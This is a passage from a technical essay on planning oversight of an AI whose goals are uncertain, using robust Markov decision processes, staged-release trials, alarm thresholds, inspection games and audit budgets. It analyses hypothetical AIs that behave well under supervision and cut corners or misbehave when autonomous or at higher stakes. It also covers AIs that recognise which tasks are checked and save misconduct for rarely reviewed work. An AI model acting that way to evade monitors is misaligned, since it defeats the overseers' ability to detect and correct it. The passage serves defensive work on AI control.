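In this example, the states are n towns joined by one-way roads. The process starts in one town and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must sum to 1. This constraint links the transition probabilities of different states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. The adversary does best by delaying every return to the starting town as long as possible. The value can fall to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some round trip visits every town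 exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is known to be NP-hard.

An overseer with a short list of hypotheses can evaluate a policy without this difficulty by computing its value under each hypothesis and taking the lowest. Finding the best policy remains harder than evaluating one, because the best setting in one state may depend on the settings chosen in other states. With three settings and ten states, there are 59,049 policies that use one fixed setting per state, and a computer can check them all, but with thirty states there are about 200 trillion.

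Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the two rectangular kinds of uncertainty set are the only ones for which equations like the robust Bellman equation give correct worst-case values whatever the rewards. Some other sets work if the rewards do not depend on the next state, but an overseer who wants to penalise incidents will often need rewards that do.

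### The percentile guarantee

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem combine robust planning with statistical estimation. They use a record of past transitions to build a confidence region that contains the true kernel with probability 1 − β, and then find the policy with the highest worst-case value over that region. If P⁰ is the true kernel, 𝒫 the region, π the resulting policy and z its worst-case value, then

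Pr(R(π, P⁰) ≥ z) ≥ Pr(P⁰ ∈ 𝒫).

The policy achieves at least its worst-case value, z, with a probability no lower than the probability that the region contains the true kernel, P⁰. This is because z is the policy's minimum value over all kernels in the region, so its actual value cannot be lower than z when the region contains P⁰. The probability of achieving at least z may be higher, since the policy can also do well when the region misses P⁰.

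In the autonomy example, the overseer needs an upper limit of about 1.2% on the incident probability before switching. By the 3/n rule, about 250 autonomous periods without an incident would support that limit with 95% confidence. The 0.2% limit for supervision would need about 1,500 supervised periods without an incident. If each limit fails at most 5% of the time, both hold at least 90% of the time, so the percentile guarantee for the whole plan is 90%, not 95%.

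These probabilities are calculated over repeated datasets drawn from P⁰, the kernel that will apply in deployment. If C is true and the record comes from tests, a different kernel produced the data. The region may then exclude P⁰ every time, and the right-hand side of the inequality can be close to zero. To cover C, the overseer has to widen the region by judgement, so the percentile guarantee is only as reliable as that judgement.

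### How much data a robust policy needs

Researchers have also studied how much data it takes to find a nearly optimal robust policy when the radius of the uncertainty set is known but its centre, the nominal kernel, is not. They usually assume that the learner can use a simulator to draw a next state for any state and action. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for KL sets and summarises those for other distances.

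In the table, M is the number of state-action pairs, L = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, ρ is the radius, and p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy's worst-case value must be within ε of the best. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Ambiguity set | Total samples |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | ML³/ε² |
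| Total variation | ML² min(1/ρ, L)/ε² |
| Chi-squared | At most ML³(1 + L max(ρ, √ρ))/ε² |
| KL, ρ below 1 | At most ML³(1 + min(exp(ρ/p), √ρ/p, 1/p) + L√ρ)/ε² |
| KL, ρ at least ln(1/p) | M/p |

With total variation, learning a robust policy never takes more data than learning an ordinary one, and it takes less once ρ exceeds 1 − γ. With KL sets, it can take much more when incidents are rare, because the adversary can make a small probability many times larger, so errors in estimating it matter more. The last row is an exception because its radius is large enough for the adversary to make any possible outcome certain, so the learner only has to find out which outcomes are possible.

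In the autonomy example, suppose the nominal incident probability is 0.1% and the uncertainty set has to allow up to 2%. This requires a radius of about 0.019 in total variation, 0.36 in chi-squared and 0.041 in KL. At γ = 0.95, the total variation set needs about as much data as an ordinary MDP. For chi-squared, the upper bound is about 13 times as much, and the matching lower bound is about 8 times. For KL, the new upper bound is about 208 times the ordinary requirement, compared with 20,000 times for the best earlier one. The best lower bound at this radius is no higher than the ordinary requirement, so the amount of data a KL set needs is still uncertain by a factor of about 200. An overseer with no reason to prefer KL can avoid this uncertainty by using total variation.

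These formulas don't predict how much data a particular decision needs, because they have to cover the hardest MDP of a given size. To apply them to the example, the overseer would have to rescale the rewards from the range −294 to 10 to the range 0 to 1. A tolerance of 10 in value then becomes about 1/30, and the formula for an ordinary MDP gives roughly 30 million samples, ignoring constants. But about 250 clean autonomous periods would be enough to change the overseer's choice, if the limit for supervision is already secure. The formulas are more useful for comparing sets than for planning tests.

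*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the standard discounted total with the long-run average reward, which suits a deployment with no planned end. It establishes the lowest possible data requirement for sa-rectangular total variation sets, but leaves other distances and learning without a simulator for future work. *ORVIT* (2025) learns while acting instead of from a simulator, in problems with a finite horizon. For chi-squared sets, its data requirement grows with the radius as it does in the best simulator-based results.

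An overseer's simulator is a test environment for the AI, where C would behave like A. Learning in real use avoids that problem, but any incidents during learning are real. It also requires the overseer to sometimes give the AI autonomy, which the robust policy in the example never does.

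## Learning which hypothesis is true while the AI is in use

The rectangular sets in the last section let an imagined adversary give the AI different goals in different states. Unless someone updates the AI, it normally has the same goals in every state, so the natural ambiguity set is a short list of whole kernels, one for each hypothesis. The AI's behaviour in one state is then evidence about its behaviour in others, so the overseer can learn during deployment, and the best policy may depend on the whole history instead of only the current state.

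### Test once, then commit

Grand-Clément demonstrates this with two kernels. A decision maker in a starting state picks one of two actions. Under the first kernel, action 1 always leads to a good state and action 2 to a bad one, and the second kernel reverses this. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the starting state. The same kernel applies throughout, but the decision maker doesn't know which one it is.

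The example applies to the overseer in the last section who could check either the AI's code or its messages. Suppose the problem is always in the code or always in the messages, and the overseer learns after each task whether the check caught it.

A stationary policy picks action 1 with the same probability x on every visit, so it earns the reward with probability x under the first kernel and 1 − x under the second. Rewards can arrive in periods 1, 3, 5 and so on, which makes the largest possible total γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). The worst-case value is this total multiplied by the smaller of x and 1 − x. The best choice is x = ½, with a value of

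½ · γ/(1 − γ²).

Another policy tosses a coin on the first visit and looks at the result. If the action led to the good state, the policy repeats it forever, and otherwise it switches to the other action forever. It loses half of the first reward on average and collects every later one:

γ/2 + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)).

At γ = 0.9, the stationary policy earns 2.37 and the learning policy 4.29, whichever kernel is true. Someone who knew the kernel from the start would earn 4.74. No policy can guarantee more than 4.29, because the first choice is always a blind guess.

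### Staged release as an experiment

In a staged release, the overseer gives the AI limited permissions at first and grants more if its record supports it. The autonomy example from the last section can show how long the first stage should last. In that example, the AI never cut corners under A, but under B it cut corners in every autonomous task and in one in twenty supervised tasks. Suppose reviewers notice every cut corner during supervision. The overseer supervises the AI for a trial period, then switches to autonomy if reviewers found no cut corners and keeps supervising otherwise.

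| Policy | Value under A | Value under B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy from the start | 190 | 58 | 46 |
| Supervision throughout | 112 | 104 | 79 |
| Seven supervised periods, then autonomy if clean | 166 | 82 | 24 |

The figures are rounded. A seven-period trial has the lowest maximum regret. A longer trial would detect B more often but would delay the gains from autonomy if A is true.

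Seven clean periods are only weak evidence against B, because they would occur with a probability of 70% if B were true. The overseer grants autonomy anyway because waiting has a large downside. Granting autonomy therefore doesn't mean the overseer has concluded that B is false, and an overseer who reports a successful trial should say whether it supports granting autonomy or rejecting B.

Maximin still selects supervision throughout, because learning cannot raise the worst-case value here. Learning can raise it in the two-kernel example, where the best action depends on which kernel is true. When one hypothesis is simply worse than the others, an overseer who wants the benefits of learning to count has to compare policies by regret or by weighting the hypotheses.

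*An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) describes a case in which the decision maker can test as often as they like before making an irreversible choice. The probability of choosing wrongly falls exponentially with the number of tests, so they can make it as small as they like, but it never reaches zero. Testing a deployed AI usually takes time or other resources, so the overseer will usually have to choose after far fewer tests than this case allows.

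A rule that depends on history can also be hard for people to predict. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) points out that pedestrians can see what a self-driving car is doing now but not what it has experienced, so they may be unable to predict a car whose policy depends on its past. Staff who work alongside an AI could have the same difficulty if its permissions change. The trial above avoids most of this difficulty because anyone can apply its rule using a log of the number of supervised periods and any corners the AI cut.

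### When early behaviour reveals nothing

An AI with other goals might behave well while little is at stake and act on those goals only when it has more to gain. For example, a mild form of C could work carefully whenever someone supervises it, like A, and always cut corners when autonomous, like B. Because A and mild C behave the same under supervision, a clean supervised trial leaves the odds between them unchanged, as the clean tests did earlier.

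Under mild C, the seven-period trial has a value of 74, compared with 112 for supervision throughout. Adding this hypothesis raises the best trial length to ten periods and the lowest maximum regret of such a trial to 32. The extra periods help only because they postpone the loss. If an incident under mild C caused a loss of 3,000 after release instead of 300, the seven-period trial would have a value of about −470.

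Mild C combines one row from A's kernel with another from B's. It describes a plausible AI, even though it resembles the artificial mixtures that make rectangular sets seem too pessimistic. The rectangular set in the last section already contained mild C, and the robust policy for that set, permanent supervision, protects against it.

Grand-Clément reruns the two-kernel example with an adversary who can pick a new kernel on every visit, so the result of one visit gives no information about the next. The decision maker's best policy is now to toss a coin every time, which looked wasteful against a fixed kernel. The guaranteed value at γ = 0.9 falls back from 4.29 to 2.37.

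Releasing the AI in several stages reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose there are five stages with rising stakes, and the AI might begin to misbehave at any of them. A long clean record at stage three is evidence against hypotheses on which misbehaviour starts at stages one to three, but it does not test for misbehaviour that starts at stage four or five. Moving to stage four is therefore another blind guess, like the first visit in the two-kernel example. Small steps limit how much the overseer risks on each guess, but an AI that waits until the final stage to misbehave will pass all the earlier ones.

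The overseer can represent this possibility without a full rectangular set. If A and B differ at each of five stages, combining their behaviour freely gives 32 hypotheses. If misbehaviour can start at any stage and then continues, there are six, including one in which it never starts. The overseer can still learn which hypothesis is true using the shorter list, which includes the AI that waits until the last stage to misbehave. The list leaves out an AI that misbehaves at stage two, stops at stage three and starts again at stage five. An overseer who finds that plausible needs the larger set.

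### Evidence on which case applies

Early behaviour is informative under hypotheses like B, because each shortcut saves the AI effort immediately and it has little reason to wait. There is more reason for pessimism under hypotheses where one large gain later is worth more to the AI than many small gains now, and an early failure would end its chance at the large gain. An AI might also follow different rules at high stakes without planning to, because its training contained few such tasks. In both cases, an overseer would see the same good behaviour at first.

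Several kinds of evidence can help the overseer decide how far to trust an early record:

- **Whether the AI can tell what is at stake.** Behaviour can't depend on stakes that the AI has no way of recognising. If realistic drills look the same to it as real high-stakes tasks, good behaviour in the drills carries over. The research on test awareness gives little reason to assume this.
- **Whether behaviour already varies with the stakes.** An overseer can compare error rates on small and large payments, for example. A rising rate is a warning. A flat one counts against a gradual change but not against a sudden change above the largest payment so far.
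- **Whether waiting would pay.** If later stages give the AI no access or influence that it lacks now, a hypothesis on which it waits for them becomes less plausible. If the final stage removes most checks, the hypothesis becomes more plausible.
- **Whether anything inside the AI changes with the stakes.** Internal measurements could reveal a difference before behaviour does, subject to the limits of the current tools.

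None of this evidence can establish that an AI will behave the same way at stakes it has never faced. A sensible compromise is to use early observations to reduce the weight of B, leave the weight of C unchanged, and plan each increase in stakes as if the AI's behaviour at the new level were a separate unknown. If A is true, this compromise loses some useful work. The amount depends on how different the new stage is from the old ones, which the overseer can partly control.

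### Planning with a hidden but fixed hypothesis

Researchers have studied this kind of planning under several names. The frameworks differ mainly in whether they assign weights to the hypotheses and whether the decision maker can observe the state.

| Framework | Assumptions | What the best policy maximises | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-model MDP | Weights on the hypotheses, visible states | Weighted average value | PSPACE-hard with history, NP-hard for fixed rules without it |
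| Multiple-environment MDP, worst-case version | No weights, visible states | Lowest value under any hypothesis | PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon |
| Hidden-model POMDP | No weights, partly hidden states | Lowest value under any hypothesis | PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, undecidable in general |
| Risk-averse Bayes-adaptive MDP | Weights, plus a degree of caution | Average over the worst outcomes | At least as hard as a multi-model MDP |

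(POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision maker sees only signals about the state. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder. No algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem.)

*Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) allows several models of the rewards and transitions, which suits medical decisions where data sources disagree. The usual aim is to maximize the weighted average reward across the models, so the policy can still do badly under a model with a small weight. *Optimization of Markov Decision Processes with Model Ambiguity* (Denton) reports a case study on preventing heart disease in which two established risk calculators disagreed. Choosing treatments with the wrong calculator lost about 5% of the achievable health benefit if one calculator was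 right and 19% if the other was. A policy that took both into account lost about 2% in either case.

That policy used only the patient's current state, so its advantage came from compromise rather than learning. Denton also describes an exact method for finding such fixed rules. It first allows a separate policy for each model, which gives an upper bound. It then forces the policies to match in one state after another and discards any partial policy that can't beat the best one found. It solved 97.9% of 240 test problems within five minutes, while two general-purpose methods solved none. With small changes, it can also maximise the worst case or minimise regret. Denton finds that accounting for several models matters most when they differ a lot, as A and C do after release.

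**Multiple-environment MDPs.** Raskin's survey covers a version with weights and a worst-case version. In both, the environment stays fixed regardless of what the decision maker learns. This assumption makes learning possible, and an overseer should check it first. Reaching an outcome with probability 1 under every hypothesis is a PSPACE-complete problem, but an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time when the number of hypotheses is fixed. An overseer with three hypotheses can therefore handle a large number of states. It is not known whether any algorithm can decide exactly if a policy reaches a target with at least a given probability, such as 99%.

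Early actions affect how much the overseer learns. *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) looks for policies under which a single observed history is enough to identify the true model. An overseer could similarly design a pilot by choosing tasks on which the remaining hypotheses predict different behaviour. However, no supervised task would distinguish A from mild C.

**Hidden-model POMDPs.** Reviewers often see only part of what an AI has done, which makes planning harder. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that worst-case planning over a finite horizon remains PSPACE-complete even if the hypotheses differ only in how likely the true state is to be revealed. In oversight, such hypotheses would describe the same AI behaviour but differ in how often misbehaviour is detected. Restricting the policy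 to the current time and the latest observation does not make the problem easy.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for a good policy with limited memory rather than a perfect policy. The method repeatedly uses a verification tool to find the model under which the current policy does worst, then adjusts the policy to do better under that model. When time runs out, it returns the best policy found and that policy's exact worst-case value. The policy achieves at least that value under every model in the set, though a better policy may exist.

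In a small example, an agent has to get past an obstacle that could be in any of three places. Policies designed for one location hit the obstacle at least once on average when it was in some other location. A policy with two memory states located the obstacle and had at most about a 2% chance of hitting it. On the largest test problem, with about 131,000 models, the best alternative method fell 36% short of the new one, but a simpler method did slightly better on two of the three smallest problems.

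Galesloot and colleagues also trained policies on only ten randomly chosen models. On the largest problem, these achieved 91% of the value of policies trained on the full set. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer whose list of hypotheses is incomplete, but the unseen models were variations on the ones in training, and a goal that nobody has thought of may not be a variation on any goal in the list.

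**Risk-averse Bayes-adaptive planning** treats the current weights on the hypotheses as part of the state, so the planner can account for what each action would reveal. It maximises the average value over the worst share α of outcomes. When α is 100%, this is the ordinary expected value, and as α shrinks, it approaches the value of the worst case.

Suppose A, B and mild C have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the hypotheses are ranked for each policy by its expected value under them. The average over the worst 15% (α = 15%) is then 109 for the seven-period trial, 107 for supervision throughout and 102 for immediate autonomy. The trial ranks first for α between about 14% and 20%, supervision below that range and autonomy above it. A stricter version also counts bad luck within a single hypothesis, so an unlucky incident under A would fall within the worst share too. In either version, the overseer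 has to defend both α and the weights, and a small weight on C has little effect unless α is also small.

### Striking off a hypothesis

Removing a hypothesis from the list lets the overseer relax safeguards that only that hypothesis required. The simplest way to rule one out is to observe something that would be impossible if it were true. Raskin calls a transition "revealing" if it can happen in some environments but not in others, and each one the decision maker sees can only shorten the list. For example, if A implied that the AI never cuts corners, seeing it cut one corner would eliminate A. But few realistic hypotheses make such strict predictions, and a reviewer might be mistaken about what the AI did. It is safer to define A as the hypothesis that the AI cuts corners in at most, say, one task in a thousand, and to require statistical evidence before eliminating it.

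A simple rule is to reject a hypothesis when its probability falls to one twentieth of its starting value. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most 5%, however often the overseer checks the record and whatever the starting probabilities were. This works for the same reason as the betting method described earlier. The starting probability divided by the current one equals the average probability of the record over all hypotheses, divided by the record's probability under this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of this ratio is never more than 1, so the ratio is unlikely ever to reach 20. If a hypothesis allows a range of error rates, using the one that fits the record best keeps the guarantee valid.

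In the example with A, B and mild C, the rule removes B after 61 clean supervised periods but never removes mild C. To limit the chance of wrongly removing B to one in a thousand, the overseer would need 137 clean periods. Both figures are far above the trial's seven periods because they are based on the evidence needed to rule out B, not on a balance between two kinds of loss.

Removing a true hypothesis can have serious consequences. In simulations, the planner from *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* earned higher rewards and was exposed to fewer threats than planners that never discard a type of threat or that rely on a single best guess. But its lower bound on expected performance applies only while the true types remain among those it considers. An overseer should therefore require stronger evidence before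 removing hypotheses under which the AI could do more damage, and keep calculating the probabilities of those already removed. If one of them starts to predict the AI's behaviour better than its rivals, the overseer should restore it.

### When an update resets the evidence

All these methods assume that the same hypothesis stays true throughout. An update to the AI, new tools or a new kind of memory can break that assumption. The record from before the change is then evidence only to the extent that the AI's goals are likely to have stayed the same.

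Let φ be the probability that an update leaves the goals unchanged, and suppose that otherwise the starting weights apply again. The new weight of each hypothesis is

φ × (weight before the update) + (1 − φ) × (starting weight).

After 61 clean periods, the weight of B has fallen from 9% to about 0.43%. The update raises it to about 1.3% if φ is 90%, and to 0.52% if φ is 99%. Both are above the 0.45% threshold for striking B off, so B goes back on the list, although in the second case a few more clean periods would be enough to remove it. The overseer also has to restart the guarantee against wrongful removal, because it applies to one unchanging AI.

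If a developer releases a major update every 30 periods and the overseer can't tell what it changed, a rule that needs 61 periods will never remove B. The two-kernel example shows how the value of learning depends on the time between changes. If the kernel can change only at known times, ten visits apart, a decision maker who tests once after each possible change can expect 9.5 of every 10 possible rewards, ignoring discounting. This falls to 7.5 if the kernel can change every second visit, and to 5 if it can change every visit. An overseer can therefore gain more from experience by grouping updates and, after each group, returning the AI to its earlier permissions until it passes a new trial.

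## Monitoring: how much to check and when to raise an alarm

For the staged trial in the last section, we assumed that reviewers notice whenever the AI cuts corners. Real monitors miss some misconduct and flag some honest work, and few overseers have the resources to check everything. The overseer therefore has to decide how much of the work to check and how suspicious it must look to trigger an alarm.

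### Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each piece of the AI's work a suspicion score. Scores for honest work follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for misconduct follow the same distribution with a mean of 2. An alarm sounds when the score is above a threshold t, so the false alarm rate is F = 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is M = Φ(t − 2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 10, and the AI misbehaves in a share p of cases (the base rate), the average cost per case is

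(1 − p)F + 10pM.

For a fixed threshold, this is a straight line from F at p = 0 to 10M at p = 1, so the worst case is the larger of F and 10M. Raising the threshold lowers F and raises M, so the worst case is smallest where F = 10M. This happens at t ≈ 0.25, with about 4% misses and 40% false alarms.

An overseer who knows the base rate can do much better. Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing*, set out the standard rule, which compares how likely a score is under misconduct with how likely it is under honest work. With these costs, the alarm should sound when that ratio is above (1 − p)/(10p). The ratio for a score x is exp(2x − 2), so the best threshold is

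t = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/(10p)].

If p is 1%, the threshold is about 2.15, which gives 56% misses and 1.6% false alarms. The miss rate is this high because honest cases outnumber cases of misconduct by 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

The minimax threshold is the best threshold for a base rate of about 31%, the rate at which the lowest achievable loss is highest. If the true rate is 1%, the minimax threshold gives a loss of 0.40 per case, compared with 0.07 for the best threshold and 0.10 for no alarm at all. In this example, an overseer who is sure that the base rate is below 4% would do better to switch the monitor off than to use the minimax threshold.

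An overseer may know only that the base rate is between, say, 1% and 5%. It could minimise the highest loss over that range. Because the loss rises until the base rate reaches 31%, this means planning for 5%. Varshney and Varshney instead minimise the maximum regret, which in the example means planning for about 2.7%.

| What the overseer knows | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
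| Base rate is 1% | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| Between 1% and 5%, lowest maximum regret | 1.64 | 36% | 5% |
| Between 1% and 5%, lowest worst-case cost | 1.32 | 25% | 9% |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 4% | 40% |

Planning for 2.7% adds at most about 0.015 to the loss per case compared with the best threshold, while planning for 5% can add 0.046. But the interval has to cover every hypothesis in H. If C might misbehave in half of its tasks after release, the interval includes 31%, and minimising the worst-case loss gives the minimax threshold again, with its 40% false alarms. Whether that many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers and how soon reviewers tire of them.

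The score distributions may be uncertain too. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) explains that the same kind of test still works if it uses the "least favorable" pair of distributions, those hardest to tell apart by the relevant measure. If misconduct might score anywhere from one to three standard deviations above honest work, the overseer has to plan for a gap of one standard deviation. The minimax threshold then misses about 7% of misconduct and flags about 69% of honest work, so an overseer may gain more from a better monitor than from a better threshold.

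### How often to check

So far, the base rate of misbehavior has not depended on monitoring, but an AI that responds to incentives may misbehave less if the overseer checks more often. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing in which the inspected party chooses whether to break the rules.

Suppose misconduct gains the AI G if nobody detects it and costs it L if the overseer does. The overseer checks a share q of tasks, and a check detects misconduct with probability d. The AI's expected gain from misconduct is (1 − qd)G − qdL. This is zero or less when

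q ≥ G / [d(G + L)].

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. With L = 4, the required checking rates are:

| Gain from undetected misconduct (G) | Checks detect half (d = 0.5) | Checks detect 80% (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 14% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 4 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Impossible | 83% |

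The checking rate should therefore vary with the temptation each task presents. Checking 40% of everything would be more than enough where the temptation is small but far too little where it is large. Avenhaus reports the same pattern from arms control, where inspectors should concentrate on areas where violations are most profitable.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honest work less attractive. If 10% of checks on honest work raise a false alarm, and the AI loses as much from a false alarm as from a real detection, the required rate for G = 1 and d = 0.5 rises from 40% to about 48%.

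The condition also assumes that the AI cannot tell which tasks the overseer will check. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to regular fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors in time. Suppose an AI recognises four checks in five and behaves well in those. If the overseer checks 40% of tasks, only about 12% of those that look unchecked to the AI are actually checked. The overseer would have to check about 77% of tasks to restore deterrence at G = 1.

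### Commitment and limited inspections

If an overseer checks often enough to deter all misconduct by the AI, the checks find nothing, and the overseer is tempted to stop checking. In Avenhaus's ticket model, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The inspector checks just often enough to make passengers indifferent between paying and not paying, and some passengers still travel without a ticket. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can prevent this by credibly announcing a policy in advance.

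An AI can respond only to the checking rate it expects. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that when audits are hidden or the auditor has not committed to them, deterrence depends on the agent's belief about the audit rate, which may be too low. The overseer should therefore tell the AI the overall rate, perhaps in its instructions, without letting it predict which tasks will be checked.

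A fixed number of checks is easier to exploit than a fixed rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with m inspections to spread over n periods, facing an opponent who can count them. If the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from a successful one, an inspector with two inspections for ten periods should use one in the first period with probability 10/56, or about 18%. The best probabilities depend only on the periods and inspections left and on the ratio of penalty to gain, so the inspector can follow them without knowing how many violations have gone unnoticed. If the inspector commits to these probabilities, the opponent acts legally while any inspections remain but breaks the rules freely once they run out. An overseer can prevent this by deciding each check with an independent random draw, but the workload is then less predictable.

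The overseer may delegate checking to another AI, which then needs an incentive to check. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that may give a persuasive but wrong answer and an auditor that pays a cost for each audit. At the balance point between them, the auditor checks with probability Ω/(r_A − r_M), where Ω is the solver's gain from misbehaving and r_A − r_M is the difference between its reward for good work and its reward when an audit exposes bad work. The solver behaves well with probability

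(r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp),

where r_catch is the auditor's reward for a correct catch, r_audit the cost of an audit and r_fp the penalty for a false positive.

The solver's penalty does not appear in the second formula, so doubling the gap between r_A and r_M does not change how often misconduct occurs. It only halves the amount of auditing. Rewarding the auditor more for catches does reduce misconduct. If the audit cost and false-positive penalty are both 0.2, increasing r_catch from 1 to 5 raises the share of good behaviour from 67% to 92%.

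Agarwal and colleagues point out that training generally does not settle at this balance point, so they keep adjusting the rewards. On programming benchmarks with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the adjustments reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

### An AI that penalties do not move

In Agarwal and colleagues' setting, a penalty is a training update that makes the penalised behaviour less likely. If nobody updates the AI's weights after release, a penalty can deter the AI only if its goals make it avoid the consequences. Otherwise, it might not care about retraining, or might expect one successful act to matter more than anything it could lose afterwards.

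If L is zero, the deterrence condition becomes qd ≥ 1, so the overseer would have to check every task and catch all misconduct. If the overseer can't do that, checks can only detect misconduct and limit the harm, so they should go where they prevent the most harm for their cost. If a check costs c, the AI misbehaves on a task with probability μ, and detection would prevent harm h, the check is worthwhile when μdh > c. This condition counts only the harm prevented by detection. When checks also deter, even those that find nothing help to prevent misconduct.

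If the overseer checks 40% of actions and each check catches a violation with probability d = 0.5, it detects one violation in five, so on average four go undetected before the first detection. Checking every action reduces that average to one. Missing one violation may be acceptable if the violations are sloppy reports. If a single violation could be catastrophic, the overseer has to check the action before it takes effect or withhold permission for it.

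Repeated audits can find lasting faults that a single audit misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three, assuming the audits are independent. If the auditor always overlooks the same fifth of faults, the chance over three audits falls to about 63%, and more audits can't raise it above 80%.

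*The Oversight Game* covers the opposite case, in which the AI is not an adversary. At each step, the AI either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. The human can intervene only if the AI has asked. The paper proves that if both sides' rewards meet certain conditions, including that asking is a burden, a move towards more autonomy that benefits the AI cannot make the human worse off. The designer has to set up the rewards to meet these conditions, and the guarantee would not apply if C were true.

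Since the overseer does not know which kind of AI is in use, one reasonable policy is to check ordinary tasks at the deterrence rate and to check every action that could cause severe harm before it takes effect. Checking at the deterrence rate protects against an AI like B if penalties influence it, and the checks on severe actions don't rely on deterrence.

### Spending a limited budget

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal who pays many agents according to what they report about themselves. The principal commits to an audit policy, and the agents then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. An audit always exposes a false report, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. If the principal's budget covers less than a critical share of the agents, everyone claiming the top category is an equilibrium under every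 audit policy. That critical share is the extra payment for the top category over the next one, divided by the penalty.

In one example, the payments are 1 and 2 and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, so the critical audit probability is 25%. As the audit probability passes that point, the principal's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9. A small cut to the audit budget near the threshold could therefore greatly reduce the payoff. The jump is sharp because all the lower-paid agents face the same incentives. The same may be true of many copies of one AI deciding whether to report a task as routine.

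Das and colleagues find that larger penalties can replace audits and never make the principal worse off. In Agarwal and colleagues' game, larger penalties reduce auditing but not misconduct. The results differ because Das and colleagues' principal commits to an audit rate, while Agarwal and colleagues' auditor cuts back when there is less misconduct to find.

Their results do not cover audits that miss some false reports, which they leave for future work. If audits exposed only half of false reports, then by the same reasoning the critical share in the example would be 50%.

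Human review also serves to measure how reliable the AI is. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a budget of human labels among tasks on which an AI makes cheap predictions. For the most accurate overall estimates, the number of labels for a task should be proportional to

√(wA/c),

where w is the task's importance, c the cost of a label, and A the variation in human answers that remains after using the AI's prediction as well as possible. A task with four times the remaining variation gets twice as many labels. Since A is unknown at first, their method learns it from the labels as they arrive and favours tasks where another label might still help a lot. It matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations and up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions.

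The method assumes that the answers within each task are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. An AI that responds to monitoring could violate this assumption by saving its misconduct for tasks that reviewers rarely see. C would then look easy to predict during testing and receive few labels afterwards. An overseer can use the square-root rule to measure ordinary errors, but should also set a minimum checking rate for each task based on how tempting misconduct would be and how much harm it could do.

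### Judging the AI by corrected work

Review improves the output, which can make the AI look more reliable than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In the paper's example, the AI's uncorrected work has a success rate of 66.7% and reviewers correct 70% of the errors. The success rate after correction is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90.

Judging the AI by the corrected output therefore overstates its reliability by 35% (0.90/0.667 ≈ 1.35). If an overseer removed the reviewers because 90% of the output was correct, only two-thirds of the output would then be correct.

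Azevedo supports this theoretical result with simulations, not field data. The size of the effect also depends on a cautious convention in the model, which treats old records as losing their value. In the example, this lowers the measured rate from the AI's assumed skill of 80% to 66.7%. Starting from 80%, the same reviewers would inflate the figure by 17.5%. In simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results granted 36% too much authority. The simulated AI did not adapt to its reviewers, who always detected the same fraction of errors.

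The same model shows when partial review cannot meet a quality target. If uncorrected work is 55% correct, reviewers correct 65% of the errors in the outputs they review, and the target is 80%, they have to review at least 85% of outputs. Even full review could not meet a target above about 84%.

Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction. In the staged trial, for example, the log should include every shortcut the AI took, even those that reviewers fixed. But even uncorrected work can make the AI look better than it is if the AI is more careful under supervision, as it is under B.

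### Monitors with the same blind spots

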